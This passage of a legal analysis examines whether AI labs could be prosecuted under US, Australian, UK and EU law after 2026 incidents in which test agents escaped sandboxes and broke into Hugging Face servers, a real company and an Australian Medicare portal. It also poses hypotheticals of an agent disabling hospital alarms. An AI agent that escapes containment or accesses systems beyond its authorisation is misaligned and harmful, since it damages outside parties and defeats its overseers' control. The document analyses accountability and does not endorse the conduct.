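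The comparison fails because Morris designed his worm to enter other people's computers, including ones where he had no account, by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. He was wrong only about how many copies it would make. On the evidence so far, OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack targets inside the sandbox. A closer comparison would be a student who built a worm for a closed laboratory network and released it there without realising that the network had a connection to the outside. The court in *Morris* did not decide whether that student would be guilty.

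Cohen and colleagues rely on *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) to argue that labs may face charges. In *Bowen*, a federal court in Georgia held that car owners had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA after a remote software update from Porsche caused damage that the company had not intended. *Bowen* has the same limit as *Morris* as a precedent, because both defendants meant to reach the computers and misjudged the effect, whereas the labs reached computers by accident.

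The same lawyers also argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off, and with even a restricted link to the internet, could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk, which they see as a plausible basis for a reckless-damage charge. They may well be right about the recklessness, but the offence also requires intentional access, and they quote that requirement without identifying the person who met it.

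### Possible ways to prove intent

The law firm Alston & Bird analyzes how a prosecutor's case could depend on how much direction a person gave the agent. If a user tells an agent to break into a company's computers, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the agent does something its operator could not reasonably have anticipated, intent becomes much harder to prove. If a user gives a vague goal to an agent known to be good at hacking, the firm suggests that a court might decide whether the break-in was foreseeable enough for the user to have knowingly taken part.

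That last suggestion would cover many offensive-capability tests, but it lowers the standard. Foreseeability is mainly a concept in negligence law because a risk can be foreseeable without anyone having foreseen it. Foreseeability can help to show what a particular engineer probably realised, but if he did not realise the risk, the access is not intentional just because he should have.

The Act also punishes attempt and conspiracy, but those charges would not help either, because both require that someone intended a break-in.

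**Wilful blindness.** Courts treat some people who avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The Supreme Court (2011) set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a civil case about a deep fryer. Pentalpha had copied a fryer made by its rival SEB. It then asked a lawyer whether it was free to sell the product, but did not tell him about the copying. The Court could see no reason for this silence except to let the company deny knowledge later.

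The test requires that the defendant both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court meant this to be stricter than recklessness, and it rejected a lower court's version under which "deliberate indifference" to a known risk was enough. Although this was a patent case, the justices took the doctrine from criminal law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) concluded that the test could apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

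To prove that OpenAI was wilfully blind when it ran the July test without its monitors, prosecutors would need to show that someone at the company believed agents were probably getting into outsiders' computers and left the monitors off to avoid finding out. Leaving them off to save time, or because nobody thought about it, would not be wilful blindness. An email from a manager asking colleagues not to look at the logs would be much better evidence than the fact that the monitors were off.

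Even that email might not be enough, because wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and the access offences require intention. The email could show that a manager knew his agents had no permission to be in a victim's computer, but not so easily that he meant them to be there. A court might extend the doctrine to cover both. However, Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in his *Global-Tech* dissent that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. His objection would be stronger if judges used the doctrine to prove intention.

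**Causing someone else's act.** Under section 2(b) of Title 18, the federal criminal code, anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is guilty as if he had done it himself, provided the act would be a crime if he or another person did it directly. Prosecutors use this rule against people who commit crimes through an innocent agent, such as a smuggler who gives a parcel of drugs to an unsuspecting courier.

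Under Section 2(b), a prosecutor in a case against a lab would not have to persuade a court that an AI agent is a legal person or has a guilty mind. The agent's break-in could count as a person's act if it would have been a crime for an employee to carry it out personally. But courts generally still require the person who caused the act to have the intent that the underlying crime demands. The smuggler is guilty because he knows what is in the parcel. In the lab cases, the people who launched the agents say they did not know where the agents would go.

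**Repeated incidents.** Kajunju's argument that a further break-in would be "at a minimum knowing" depends on what counts as knowledge. According to Berris, the Senate report on the 1986 law used much the same test as the Model Penal Code, under which a person acts knowingly if they are aware that a result is "practically certain to follow".

Anthropic's figures show how hard this would be to apply. Three break-ins in 141,006 test runs come to about one for every 47,000 runs. If that rate held and each run was independent of the others, one more run would have about a 0.002 per cent chance of leading to a break-in, and another 141,006 runs would have about a 95 per cent chance of leading to at least one. (With three break-ins expected, the chance of none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent.) So a manager who approved another 141,006 runs would be close to practical certainty, but an engineer who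 started a single run would be nowhere near it.

A court probably would not convict the manager on this basis. A construction company that puts up enough tall buildings can be almost certain that a worker will eventually die, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing him. The figures also depend on what the lab did after the earlier incidents. If it closed the open connection, the old rate is a poor guide to the next test. If it left the connection open, the rate for the affected tests may be far higher than one in 47,000, since the total may include many runs that had no route to the internet.

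Kajunju's argument is stronger as a claim about evidence. Juries routinely infer intent from conduct, and Alston & Bird name several facts that could strengthen that inference, including ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour. But these facts would often show only that staff were willing to risk a break-in, which is recklessness, not intent.

A direct complaint from a victim would be more useful to prosecutors. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case, Amazon objected to Perplexity's AI-powered browser, which logged in to Amazon customers' accounts with their permission and shopped for them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and alleged that the access continued. According to Alston & Bird, the trial judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some claims, and focused largely on the access after Amazon withdrew permission, rather than on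 whether a person had directed each visit. When the firm wrote in July 2026, the order against Perplexity was on hold during an appeal.

The Department of Justice also treats a clear written demand to stop as possible proof of knowledge. Hugging Face could not have sent one during the attack, because it did not know whose agents were on its servers.

### California's computer-crime law

State prosecutors could use California Penal Code section 502, which is in some ways more helpful to them than the CFAA. It punishes anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" any computer, computer system or network. The phrase "causes to be accessed" fits a company that launches an agent better than the federal wording does, and a prosecutor would not need a separate rule like section 2(b) to connect the company to the agent's access. "Knowingly" is also a lower standard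 than "intentionally". Under California's general definition, it requires knowing the relevant facts, but not knowing that the act is illegal.

So Kajunju's argument has a better chance in a California court, where a manager who was practically certain that his agents would enter an outside system could not defend himself by saying he had not wanted them to. But a manager who knew only that they might would still have a defence, because Section 502 has no offence based on recklessness. Every offence in its main list begins with "knowingly", including those for damaging data and introducing malicious software, so in this respect it is narrower than the CFAA.

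The penalties vary with the harm. The more serious offences, such as taking or destroying data without permission, carry up to three years' imprisonment. A first offence of simple unauthorised access that injures nobody carries only a small fine, but the maximum rises to three years if the victim has to spend more than $5,000 responding.

California has also passed a law that stops companies from escaping liability merely by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Alston & Bird note that it applies to civil cases. It could therefore help Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, but it would not help a district attorney who had to prove knowledge under section 502.

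### Applying the law to three cases

Most of the elements of the offence are present in the Hugging Face attack. The agents entered protected computers without authorisation, took information, and probably caused damage by running their own code on 41 servers. Hugging Face must have spent money on its response, which counts as loss. There is also a serious argument that OpenAI was reckless about damage, since it had left its monitors off and let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

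A prosecutor could not use the information, reckless-damage or damage-and-loss offences, because they require a person to have intentionally accessed a system, and that element is missing here. The intentional-damage offence fails because nobody appears to have wanted to damage anything. A charge under section 502 would also fail unless someone at OpenAI knew that the agents were entering outside systems.

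This conclusion depends on OpenAI's claim that none of its staff knew about the break-in until 20 July. Messages showing that an employee knew about the attack while it was under way and let it continue would change the case considerably. Evidence that staff knew only that agents had reached the internet would help less. It would strengthen the argument about recklessness, but it would not show that staff knew the agents had broken into anyone else's computer.

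In Anthropic's misconfigured test of Claude Opus 4.7, a real company shared the fictional target's name. Anthropic's staff intended an attack on an imaginary company in a simulation, which is legal. A prosecutor might argue that they intended an attack and got one, but they did not intend to attack a real company. Similarly, a marksman who fires at a target on a shooting range and hits a passer-by he did not know was there meant to fire, but not to shoot a person.

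Intentional access is therefore missing here too, and so is knowledge of the facts that made the access unauthorised, because someone who believes that a computer is part of a simulation does not know that its real owner has refused permission. The case is also weaker than the one against OpenAI. Staff who never realised that the connection might be open were at most negligent, even about the deleted records, and none of these federal offences covers negligent access.

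Suppose a lab's agents have broken into two outside companies during tests. A security engineer writes to the head of testing that the agents got out through a particular connection, which is still open, and that the next test could end the same way. The head of testing reads the message, decides that closing the connection would delay a product launch, and runs the next test without closing it. An agent breaks into a third company and corrupts its customer records, which cost $40,000 to restore.

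The head of testing knew of a serious risk and took that risk for a poor reason, so recklessness about the damage should be easy to prove. He also knew that the lab had no permission to enter other companies' systems. The case still fails on intentional access, because he knew from the warning only that a break-in could happen, and he did not want one. This result is strange because he behaved much worse than Morris, a student who intended to get into other people's computers but released his worm to make a point about security.

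A stronger warning would make the result less certain. Suppose the engineer had written that every test with the connection open had ended in a break-in. The head of testing would then have been close to practical certainty that another test would end the same way, which should satisfy California's knowledge requirement. Under the CFAA, the outcome would depend on whether the court accepted practical certainty as a form of intent. Berris reports that one appeals court has defined "intentionally" as acting "deliberately and not by accident", and a prosecutor could argue that a person who knowingly sets a break-in in motion has acted deliberately. The defence would point to the Senate report and to Congress's decision to replace "knowingly" with the stricter "intentionally".

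The prosecution's case would be strongest if the head of testing learned from an alert during the test that an agent was inside the third company's servers, and left it running to see how far it could get. A jury could then find that he intended the access from that moment. If the agent corrupted the records after the alert, he could face up to five years in prison for reckless damage, because the $40,000 repair bill is well over the $5,000 threshold. If it corrupted them before the alert, the prosecution would have to look for later damage or charge him with obtaining whatever information the agent took while he watched.

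## Criminal recklessness and negligence, and whether computer damage falls within them

US law has no general crime of carelessness that a prosecutor could charge when they cannot prove intentional access. People who carelessly harm others can usually expect a lawsuit, but face prosecution only where a statute makes that kind of carelessness a crime. Most such statutes concern deaths, serious injuries, fires or pollution.

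Courts pay close attention to a statute's wording. *United States v. Boylan* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) concerned a dive boat captain who had set no night patrol to watch for fire and had never trained his crew to fight one. The boat caught fire off California in 2019, killing thirty-four people, and the captain received a four-year sentence. He appealed, arguing that the jury could have convicted him without finding gross negligence. The court held that ordinary negligence was enough because the seaman's manslaughter statute, which covers deaths aboard ships, expressly includes "negligence". The same court requires gross negligence for the general federal offence of involuntary manslaughter, which is worded differently.

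### Offences closest to unsafe testing

The table sets out four offences that punish carelessness. The first comes from the Model Penal Code, and state versions vary.

| Offence | Fault required | Harm required | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment (Model Penal Code) | Recklessness | Danger of death or serious injury | 1 year |
| Involuntary manslaughter (California) | Criminal negligence | A death | 4 years |
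| Seaman's manslaughter (federal) | Ordinary negligence | A death connected with a ship | 10 years |
| Negligent pollution (Clean Water Act) | Ordinary negligence | A pollutant reaching protected water | 1 year for a first offence |

Reckless endangerment looks like the most useful charge against a lab because prosecutors can bring it before anyone gets hurt, but it requires danger to people. Running code on Hugging Face's servers and copying its repositories put nobody's life at risk, as far as anyone has reported. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also has no general offence of this kind.

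Prosecutors have an easier task under the Clean Water Act, as the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hanousek* (1999) shows. Hanousek supervised a quarrying project beside an Alaskan railway, where an oil pipeline ran within a few feet of the tracks. Before he took over, a contractor had taken the usual precaution of covering about 300 feet of the pipe with railway ties, sand and gravel. The only protection added under Hanousek was a movable platform for the backhoe. A contractor's employee drove the backhoe off the platform to clear rocks from the track and broke the pipe, spilling between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil into the Skagway River. Hanousek's sentence included six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine.

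Hanousek argued that the jury should have been required to find a gross deviation from reasonable care. The judges disagreed, because Congress had written "negligently" in this part of the Act and "gross negligence" in another. They also found it constitutional to punish ordinary negligence by someone who knows he is working around something dangerous and should expect strict regulation. The Tenth Circuit read the Act the same way in *United States v. Ortiz* (2005) and held that a defendant need not know that the pollutant's path leads to protected water.

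Hanousek's case closely resembles a lab's. He neglected a customary precaution on a hazardous job, and OpenAI ran its test without monitors that it already used on much of its other work. But no similar statute punishes negligent damage to computers. If an agent under test opened the gates of a sewage works and polluted a river, negligence alone might make the agent's operators guilty under the Clean Water Act, but it would not make them guilty if the agent wiped the works' billing records instead.

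Stolen data and lost working time usually fall outside all four offences for the same reason. The Model Penal Code's offence of recklessly damaging property covers only tangible property, which leaves out copied files. The CFAA punishes reckless damage to data, but only after intentional access. So a lab could be grossly careless with a stranger's data and still commit none of these crimes. An outage at a hospital or an emergency call centre is different because it can put people in danger.

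### Three prosecutions after disasters

BP pleaded guilty to 14 counts after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, 11 counts were for manslaughter, one was for obstructing Congress, and two were under environmental laws. The judge ordered BP to pay $4 billion and put it on probation for five years, with outside monitors for safety and ethics. BP admitted that its two senior supervisors on the rig had seen clear signs that oil and gas were flowing into the well and had not taken obvious steps to prevent a blowout. Prosecutors brought the death counts under the seaman's manslaughter law, according to MPR News' *BP to pay $4.5 billion in oil spill settlement* (2012), so BP had to admit only ordinary negligence.

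The manslaughter cases against the supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, failed. The Justice Department had charged each with 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter, 11 of involuntary manslaughter and one Clean Water Act violation. The Fifth Circuit (2015) upheld the dismissal of the seaman's manslaughter counts because neither man was the kind of ship's worker the statute covers. BP had already pleaded guilty under the same statute on the basis of the two men's negligence.

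Prosecutors later dropped the involuntary manslaughter counts too, after deciding the case did not amount to gross negligence, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*. *Manslaughter Charges Dropped In BP Oil Spill Case* (McConnaughey and Kunzelman, 2015) reported that testimony in the civil cases helped change their minds. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the pollution charge, a misdemeanour, and received 10 months' probation, the Associated Press (2016) reported. His plea deal also included 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution, according to Insurance Journal (2016). A jury acquitted Kaluza of the pollution charge.

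**Pacific Gas and Electric.** On 8 November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission tower owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, and started a fire that reached Paradise, seven miles away, in less than an hour and a half. The Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020) attributes 84 deaths and the destruction of about 18,800 buildings to the fire. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, KQED reported. The fine was at most $3.5 million, or about $42,000 for each death, plus $500,000 to cover the investigation, according to the Times Republican's *Profits over safety utility blamed in fire that killed 85* (2020). Prosecutors considered charging individuals but decided they lacked the evidence.

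Their case relied heavily on what the company already knew. The district attorney's report, which the consumer group The Utility Reform Network (2020) filed with the state's utility regulator, describes a 1987 laboratory test in which PG&E found similar wear on hooks from another part of the same original line. In 2010 consultants recommended more inspection of PG&E's ageing equipment, and the company essentially ignored their advice. In June 2018 PG&E's laboratory estimated that the plates that hold such hooks on a different line would last 97 to 100 years. The hook that broke five months later was at least 97 years old.

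Prosecutors could also quote a California statute, in force since January 2017, that required utilities such as PG&E to maintain their lines in a way that would minimise the risk of catastrophic wildfire.

**Don Blankenship.** Blankenship was chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. An explosion there in April 2010 killed 29 miners. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to break mine-safety standards and defraud inspectors, making false statements, and securities fraud, but never with causing the deaths. According to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Blankenship* (2017), the jury convicted him only of conspiring to break the safety standards, a misdemeanour. The judge gave him the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

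The evidence against him was unusually direct. Inspectors had found 549 violations at the mine in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports of them. He told the man in charge of the mine that paying fines cost less than obeying the safety laws. He also recorded his own conversations. In one, which the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* quotes, he said that, after a fatal accident, a safety official's written warning would be "a terrible [document] to be in discovery". (Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which the two sides hand over documents.)

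Blankenship argued on appeal that a "willful" violation had to be a knowing one, but the Fourth Circuit held that reckless disregard of the standards was enough. Prosecutors also won four other convictions over the mine, and the company that bought Massey agreed to a resolution of more than $200 million, according to the Justice Department's *Blankenship sentenced to a year in Federal prison*.

### What a testing incident would supply

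BP and PG&E could be convicted of manslaughter only because people died. Blankenship's offence was conspiring to break safety standards, which did not require a death. Still, it is hard to imagine the authorities spending more than five years on the investigation if 29 people had not died. Nobody is known to have been killed or hurt in the 2026 testing incidents.

Labs also have no equivalent of the mine-safety standards, so no specific rule makes it a crime to fail to check a sandbox's connections or monitor a test. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Those policies could help to show what careful staff would have done, but breaking them is not in itself a crime. In the dive-boat case, the judge told jurors that even the captain's violation of a regulation was not enough, by itself, to convict him.

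A testing incident could more easily leave a record of ignored warnings. The nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

The warnings OpenAI has acknowledged are weaker evidence than those in the PG&E and Massey cases. PG&E's laboratory had examined the kind of wear that later caused the fire, and Massey's safety official had told Blankenship that miners could die. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet and move through the company's network, but no published evidence suggests they foresaw a danger to anyone's life.

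### A hospital patient dies

Suppose a California lab is testing an agent with its attack filters and monitors off. An engineer warns the head of testing in writing that agents in this test can reach the internet and have already broken into an outside company. The head of testing lets the test continue because stopping would delay a product launch. An agent then breaks into a hospital and disables the system that sends alarms from bedside monitors to the nurses. A patient's heart stops during the night, no nurse receives the alarm, and the patient dies. Prosecutors consider a charge of involuntary manslaughter.

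Prosecutors would first have to address whether the lab owed the victims a legal duty. The district attorney in the PG&E case had to show such a duty because he was prosecuting the company for failing to maintain its equipment. No comparable statute requires AI labs to protect hospitals. But the lab also acted, by running the agent, and California's manslaughter law covers someone who does a lawful but potentially deadly act without due caution. Prosecutors would therefore do better to charge the lab with running a dangerous test than with failing to monitor it.

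The death must also fall "within the risk foreseeably created" by the lab's conduct, a test the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Hanousek*. No one needs to have foreseen the particular hospital or patient. Under the Model Penal Code's version, the harm can fall on someone other than the person the defendant put at risk. But staff who expected an agent to copy some files would not necessarily have foreseen a death.

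How foreseeable the death was could depend on when the test took place. At the start of 2026, a lab could have argued that an agent escaping a test and shutting down a hospital was far-fetched. At a public hearing on 30 September, Senator Hawley gave the example of a model crashing a hospital's emergency room, and by then several labs had disclosed break-ins. A lab testing in December would find that argument much harder to make.

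Causation may be harder to prove. Prosecutors would have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the patient would have lived if the agent had not disabled the alarms. She was already seriously ill, so the defence could call doctors to testify that she might have died anyway. After the Camp Fire, the Butte County district attorney charged PG&E with 84 deaths but left out an 85th because he could not prove that the utility had caused it, the Times Republican reported.

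Prosecutors would still need to prove a gross deviation from ordinary care. The lab could justify turning off the filters because it needed to measure the agent's full ability. It would find it much harder to explain why it ran the test without monitors and kept going after a written warning about a real break-in. A jury could reasonably find that the head of testing was criminally negligent, and perhaps reckless.

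The result would probably change if the staff had wrongly believed that the agent had no internet access, as Anthropic says its staff did. Failing to check a connection may be only ordinary negligence, which is enough for a lawsuit but not for manslaughter in California. Gross negligence can be hard to prove. In the BP case, prosecutors concluded that they could not prove it, even though BP admitted that its supervisors had seen clear signs of danger and not acted on them.

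### Whether the model's choices break the chain of causation

The lab's lawyers might argue that the agent caused the death, because it chose to attack the hospital and nobody told it to. Courts sometimes accept a similar argument about people. If a car's owner leaves it unlocked and a thief steals it and deliberately kills someone with it, the thief's decision normally relieves the owner of responsibility for the death.

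Prosecutors would reply that an intervening act does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable. A contractor's employee, not Hanousek, hit the pipeline after driving the backhoe off the platform that protected it. The trial judge asked jurors to decide whether Hanousek's conduct had a "direct and substantial connection" to the spill, and whether the spill would have happened without it. The jury found that his own negligence had caused the spill, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

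On that test the lab is in a worse position than Hanousek. He did not want anyone to hit the pipe, whereas the lab told its agent to attack computers. The attack reached the wrong computers, but the head of testing had a written warning that this could happen.

The lab could point out that the backhoe operator was only careless, while the agent picked its target. That difference would matter if the agent were human, partly because the law can punish a person for that choice. It cannot punish an AI model, so a court that treated the model's choice as a new cause would leave nobody criminally responsible for the death. In Jack Nelson's comparison, the tiger decides whom to bite, but the owner who left the cage unlocked still helped cause the injury.

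The prosecution's reply has limits, because knowing that agents sometimes misbehave does not make everything they do foreseeable. Suppose the lab asked its agent only to look for flaws in a program, but the agent phoned a hospital ward, pretended to be a doctor and changed a patient's prescription, and the patient died. If no earlier test had produced anything similar, a jury might well find that the death was too remote from any risk the staff knew about. The labs' published incident reports will make this defence harder, since each new kind of misbehaviour they describe becomes easier to foresee.

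In civil cases, California law already rules out the objection by barring defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on that law, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In a criminal trial, prosecutors would still have to prove causation to the jury. They would have a good chance in the hospital case, where the medical evidence would probably be a bigger obstacle than the agent's choices.

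If a nurse happened to walk past the patient's room and saved her, the lab's conduct would be the same, but there would be no death and so no manslaughter. In a state with a reckless-endangerment law, the head of testing could still face a misdemeanour charge. In California, which has no such law, prosecutors would have to rely on the computer-crime statutes and prove that he knew the agent was entering other people's systems.

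## Computer-crime and corporate-fault law in Australia, the UK and the EU

A lab that tests in California can have victims anywhere, and the country where a victim's computer is located can apply its own criminal law. Australia has already had to consider doing so.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was meant to have internet access, but nobody had told it to hack anything. The *Terms of Reference* for a government review of the episode, written by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), describes the work as "an internet research task". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried unsuccessfully to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June Canberra time (18 June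 in California), it then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

The portal mostly serves researchers who want aggregate figures. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

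OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the email, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days. Government staff opened the email on 11 September but did not confirm the weakness until 15 September, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

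Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September. He said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A prosecutor could use this to prove that the access was unauthorised, but not that anyone knew in June that it was.

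There is no public sign that police opened an investigation, and Services Australia would not say whether it would involve them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a journalist asked Albanese on 10 November whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

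### What Australia proposes

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found OpenAI's notice inadequate in timing and method, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and to bring AI legislation to Parliament in 2027.

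The review also asked the Attorney-General's Department to consider two changes to criminal law, in consultation with the Australian Federal Police. One would attach criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other would create a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model that behaves harmfully and does not take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

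Australia has had an offence of this type for foreign bribery since 2024. If someone working for a company bribes a foreign official for its benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version would let prosecutors concentrate on a lab's precautions instead of its employees' intentions, which cause them difficulty under the existing offences. The government has so far published only an outline. It has not said how serious the harm must be, or whether the company would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have broken the new law.

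### Australia's existing computer offences

Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, identified unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data as the most obvious current charge in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). He was not sure anyone had committed this offence, and thought AI agents were "a poor fit for offences of this kind", for much the same reasons Bailey and Raj gave for doubting a CFAA charge.

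The table compares this offence with its nearest relatives in Australia, the UK and the EU.

| Offence | What the defendant must intend or know | Role of recklessness | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Criminal Code section 478.1: access to or modification of restricted data | Intends the access or modification and knows it is unauthorised | Not enough for the access | 2 years |
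| Australia, Criminal Code section 477.2: modification of data to cause impairment | Knows the modification is unauthorised | Enough for the impairment | 10 years |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act section 1: unauthorised access | Intends to secure access and knows it is unauthorised | Not enough | 2 years |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act section 3: acts impairing a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised | Enough for the impairment | 10 years |
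| UK, Computer Misuse Act section 3ZA: acts causing or risking serious damage | Knows the act is unauthorised | Enough for the serious damage | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| EU, Directive 2013/40 article 3: illegal access | Intends access without right, past a security measure | Not enough | Set by each country; the maximum must be at least 2 years |

Two definitions make the Australian offences somewhat wider than those in the CFAA. A person "causes" unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so a prosecutor could argue that launching an agent is enough. A person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Practical certainty of a break-in would therefore count as intention in Australia, whereas the CFAA leaves that question open.

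On the Medicare facts, the access offence still fails. Staff had set the agent a research task, and nothing published shows that they expected a break-in. OpenAI's strongest warnings, the alert of 27 June and the internal outage of 4 July, came after the Medicare breach. Only the observations of late May came before it, and those concerned agents that were on the internet without permission, whereas this agent was allowed to be there. The defence could also dispute whether the files were "restricted data", meaning data behind an access control system, because the agent needed no account or password to reach them.

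The Code's definition of intention would help Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents. OpenAI says its review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and it has notified dozens of outside organisations. A manager who approves work on that scale again without fixing the causes may well be aware that some agent will break into a system.

Prosecutors could also try section 477.2. Unlike the American reckless-damage offence, it does not expressly require intent to access the computer. Where the Code specifies no mental element for a result, recklessness is the default. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a manager need only have been reckless about whether the agent would alter a stranger's data, provided he knew that the lab had no permission to alter it. The defence would reply that nobody can know a modification is unauthorised without knowing that it will happen. The defence's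 reading is more natural. The prosecution's reading is at least arguable, and it would help against the head of testing who left a known connection open but escapes liability under the CFAA.

The Medicare agent modified data when it created the test file, and the offence does not require actual impairment. The missing element is a person who recognised a substantial risk of impairment and took it anyway.

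A conviction would cost OpenAI very little in fines. Under the general formula for converting prison terms into fines, a court in June 2026 could have fined a company at most about A$198,000 for the access offence and A$990,000 for the impairment offence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who wants Australia to prosecute, said it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

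### A company's culture as proof of fault

Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code has an unusual way of finding fault in the company itself. It attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes any attitude, policy, rule or practice across the company or in the part where the offence took place.

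This is the main way an Australian case could be stronger than an American one. A US prosecutor normally has to find an employee who committed the crime before charging the employer. An Australian prosecutor could offer evidence of how a lab habitually worked, such as running agents without safeguards, failing to pass on alerts, or resuming tests after an escape. If a team routinely let agents enter any system a task led them to, a court might find that the company had tacitly permitted unauthorised access, even though no single engineer intended it.

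There are two difficulties with this. First, an employee, officer or agent of the company must still have carried out the physical part of the offence, so the prosecutor would have to treat the launch of the AI agent as that person's act. ("Agent" of the company means someone with authority to act for it, and a court would be unlikely to include software, which has no legal personality.) Second, the culture must have led to the offence charged. A company that is careless about monitoring does not necessarily tolerate hacking, and OpenAI would say that it could not have permitted something none of its managers had imagined. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, so there is little case law on how much evidence they would need.

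For the Medicare breach, the evidence would have to show how the team behind the research task worked in June, before the company had found most of its incidents. The argument would be easier to make about a breach next year if the same practices continued.

Section 12.4 would suit the facts better, but it applies only to offences of negligence, and the computer offences are not negligence offences. It allows a court to find a company negligent by combining the conduct of many employees, and to take account of poor supervision and poor systems for passing on information. That closely describes what happened at OpenAI, where the incident leaders say they did not know in July what another team had known in May.

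### The UK

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 resembles the Australian Code. Under section 1, the defendant need not have had a particular computer in mind, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the lab chose the victim. But the defendant must intend to secure access and know that the access is unauthorised. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a British health portal in the same way, a section 1 charge would fail for the same reason as in Australia.

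Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, and section 3ZA covers recklessness about serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Both apply to anyone who does the act or causes it to be done. But the defendant must know at the time that the act is unauthorised, so recklessness satisfies only part of the mental element. Staff who believe an agent is reading public statistics do not have that knowledge.

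Section 3ZA could make a real difference in a graver case. It applies to an act that creates a significant risk of serious damage, including disruption of health services, even if the damage never happens. Suppose the agent that disabled the bedside alarms had attacked a London hospital, and a passing nurse had saved the patient. A British prosecutor could still charge a head of testing who knew the agent was inside the hospital's systems and left it running. The maximum sentence would be at least 14 years.

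Convicting the company has traditionally been harder. English courts attributed a crime to a company only if the person who committed it was its "directing mind and will", which in a large business usually meant someone at or near board level. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed this rule by making the company guilty too if a senior manager commits a listed offence while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. A lab's head of testing might well qualify.

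However, the 2023 list covers economic crimes such as fraud, bribery and money laundering, and leaves out offences under the Computer Misuse Act. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, extends the rule to all criminal offences committed after the change takes effect. A senior manager must still have committed the crime, including its mental element. Britain's "failure to prevent" offences do not require a guilty manager, but they cover bribery, fraud and the facilitation of tax evasion, not hacking.

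### The EU

Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish illegal access to computer systems and illegal interference with systems and data, if the act is intentional and without right. According to its preamble, it does not impose criminal liability on a person who did not know that the access was unauthorised.

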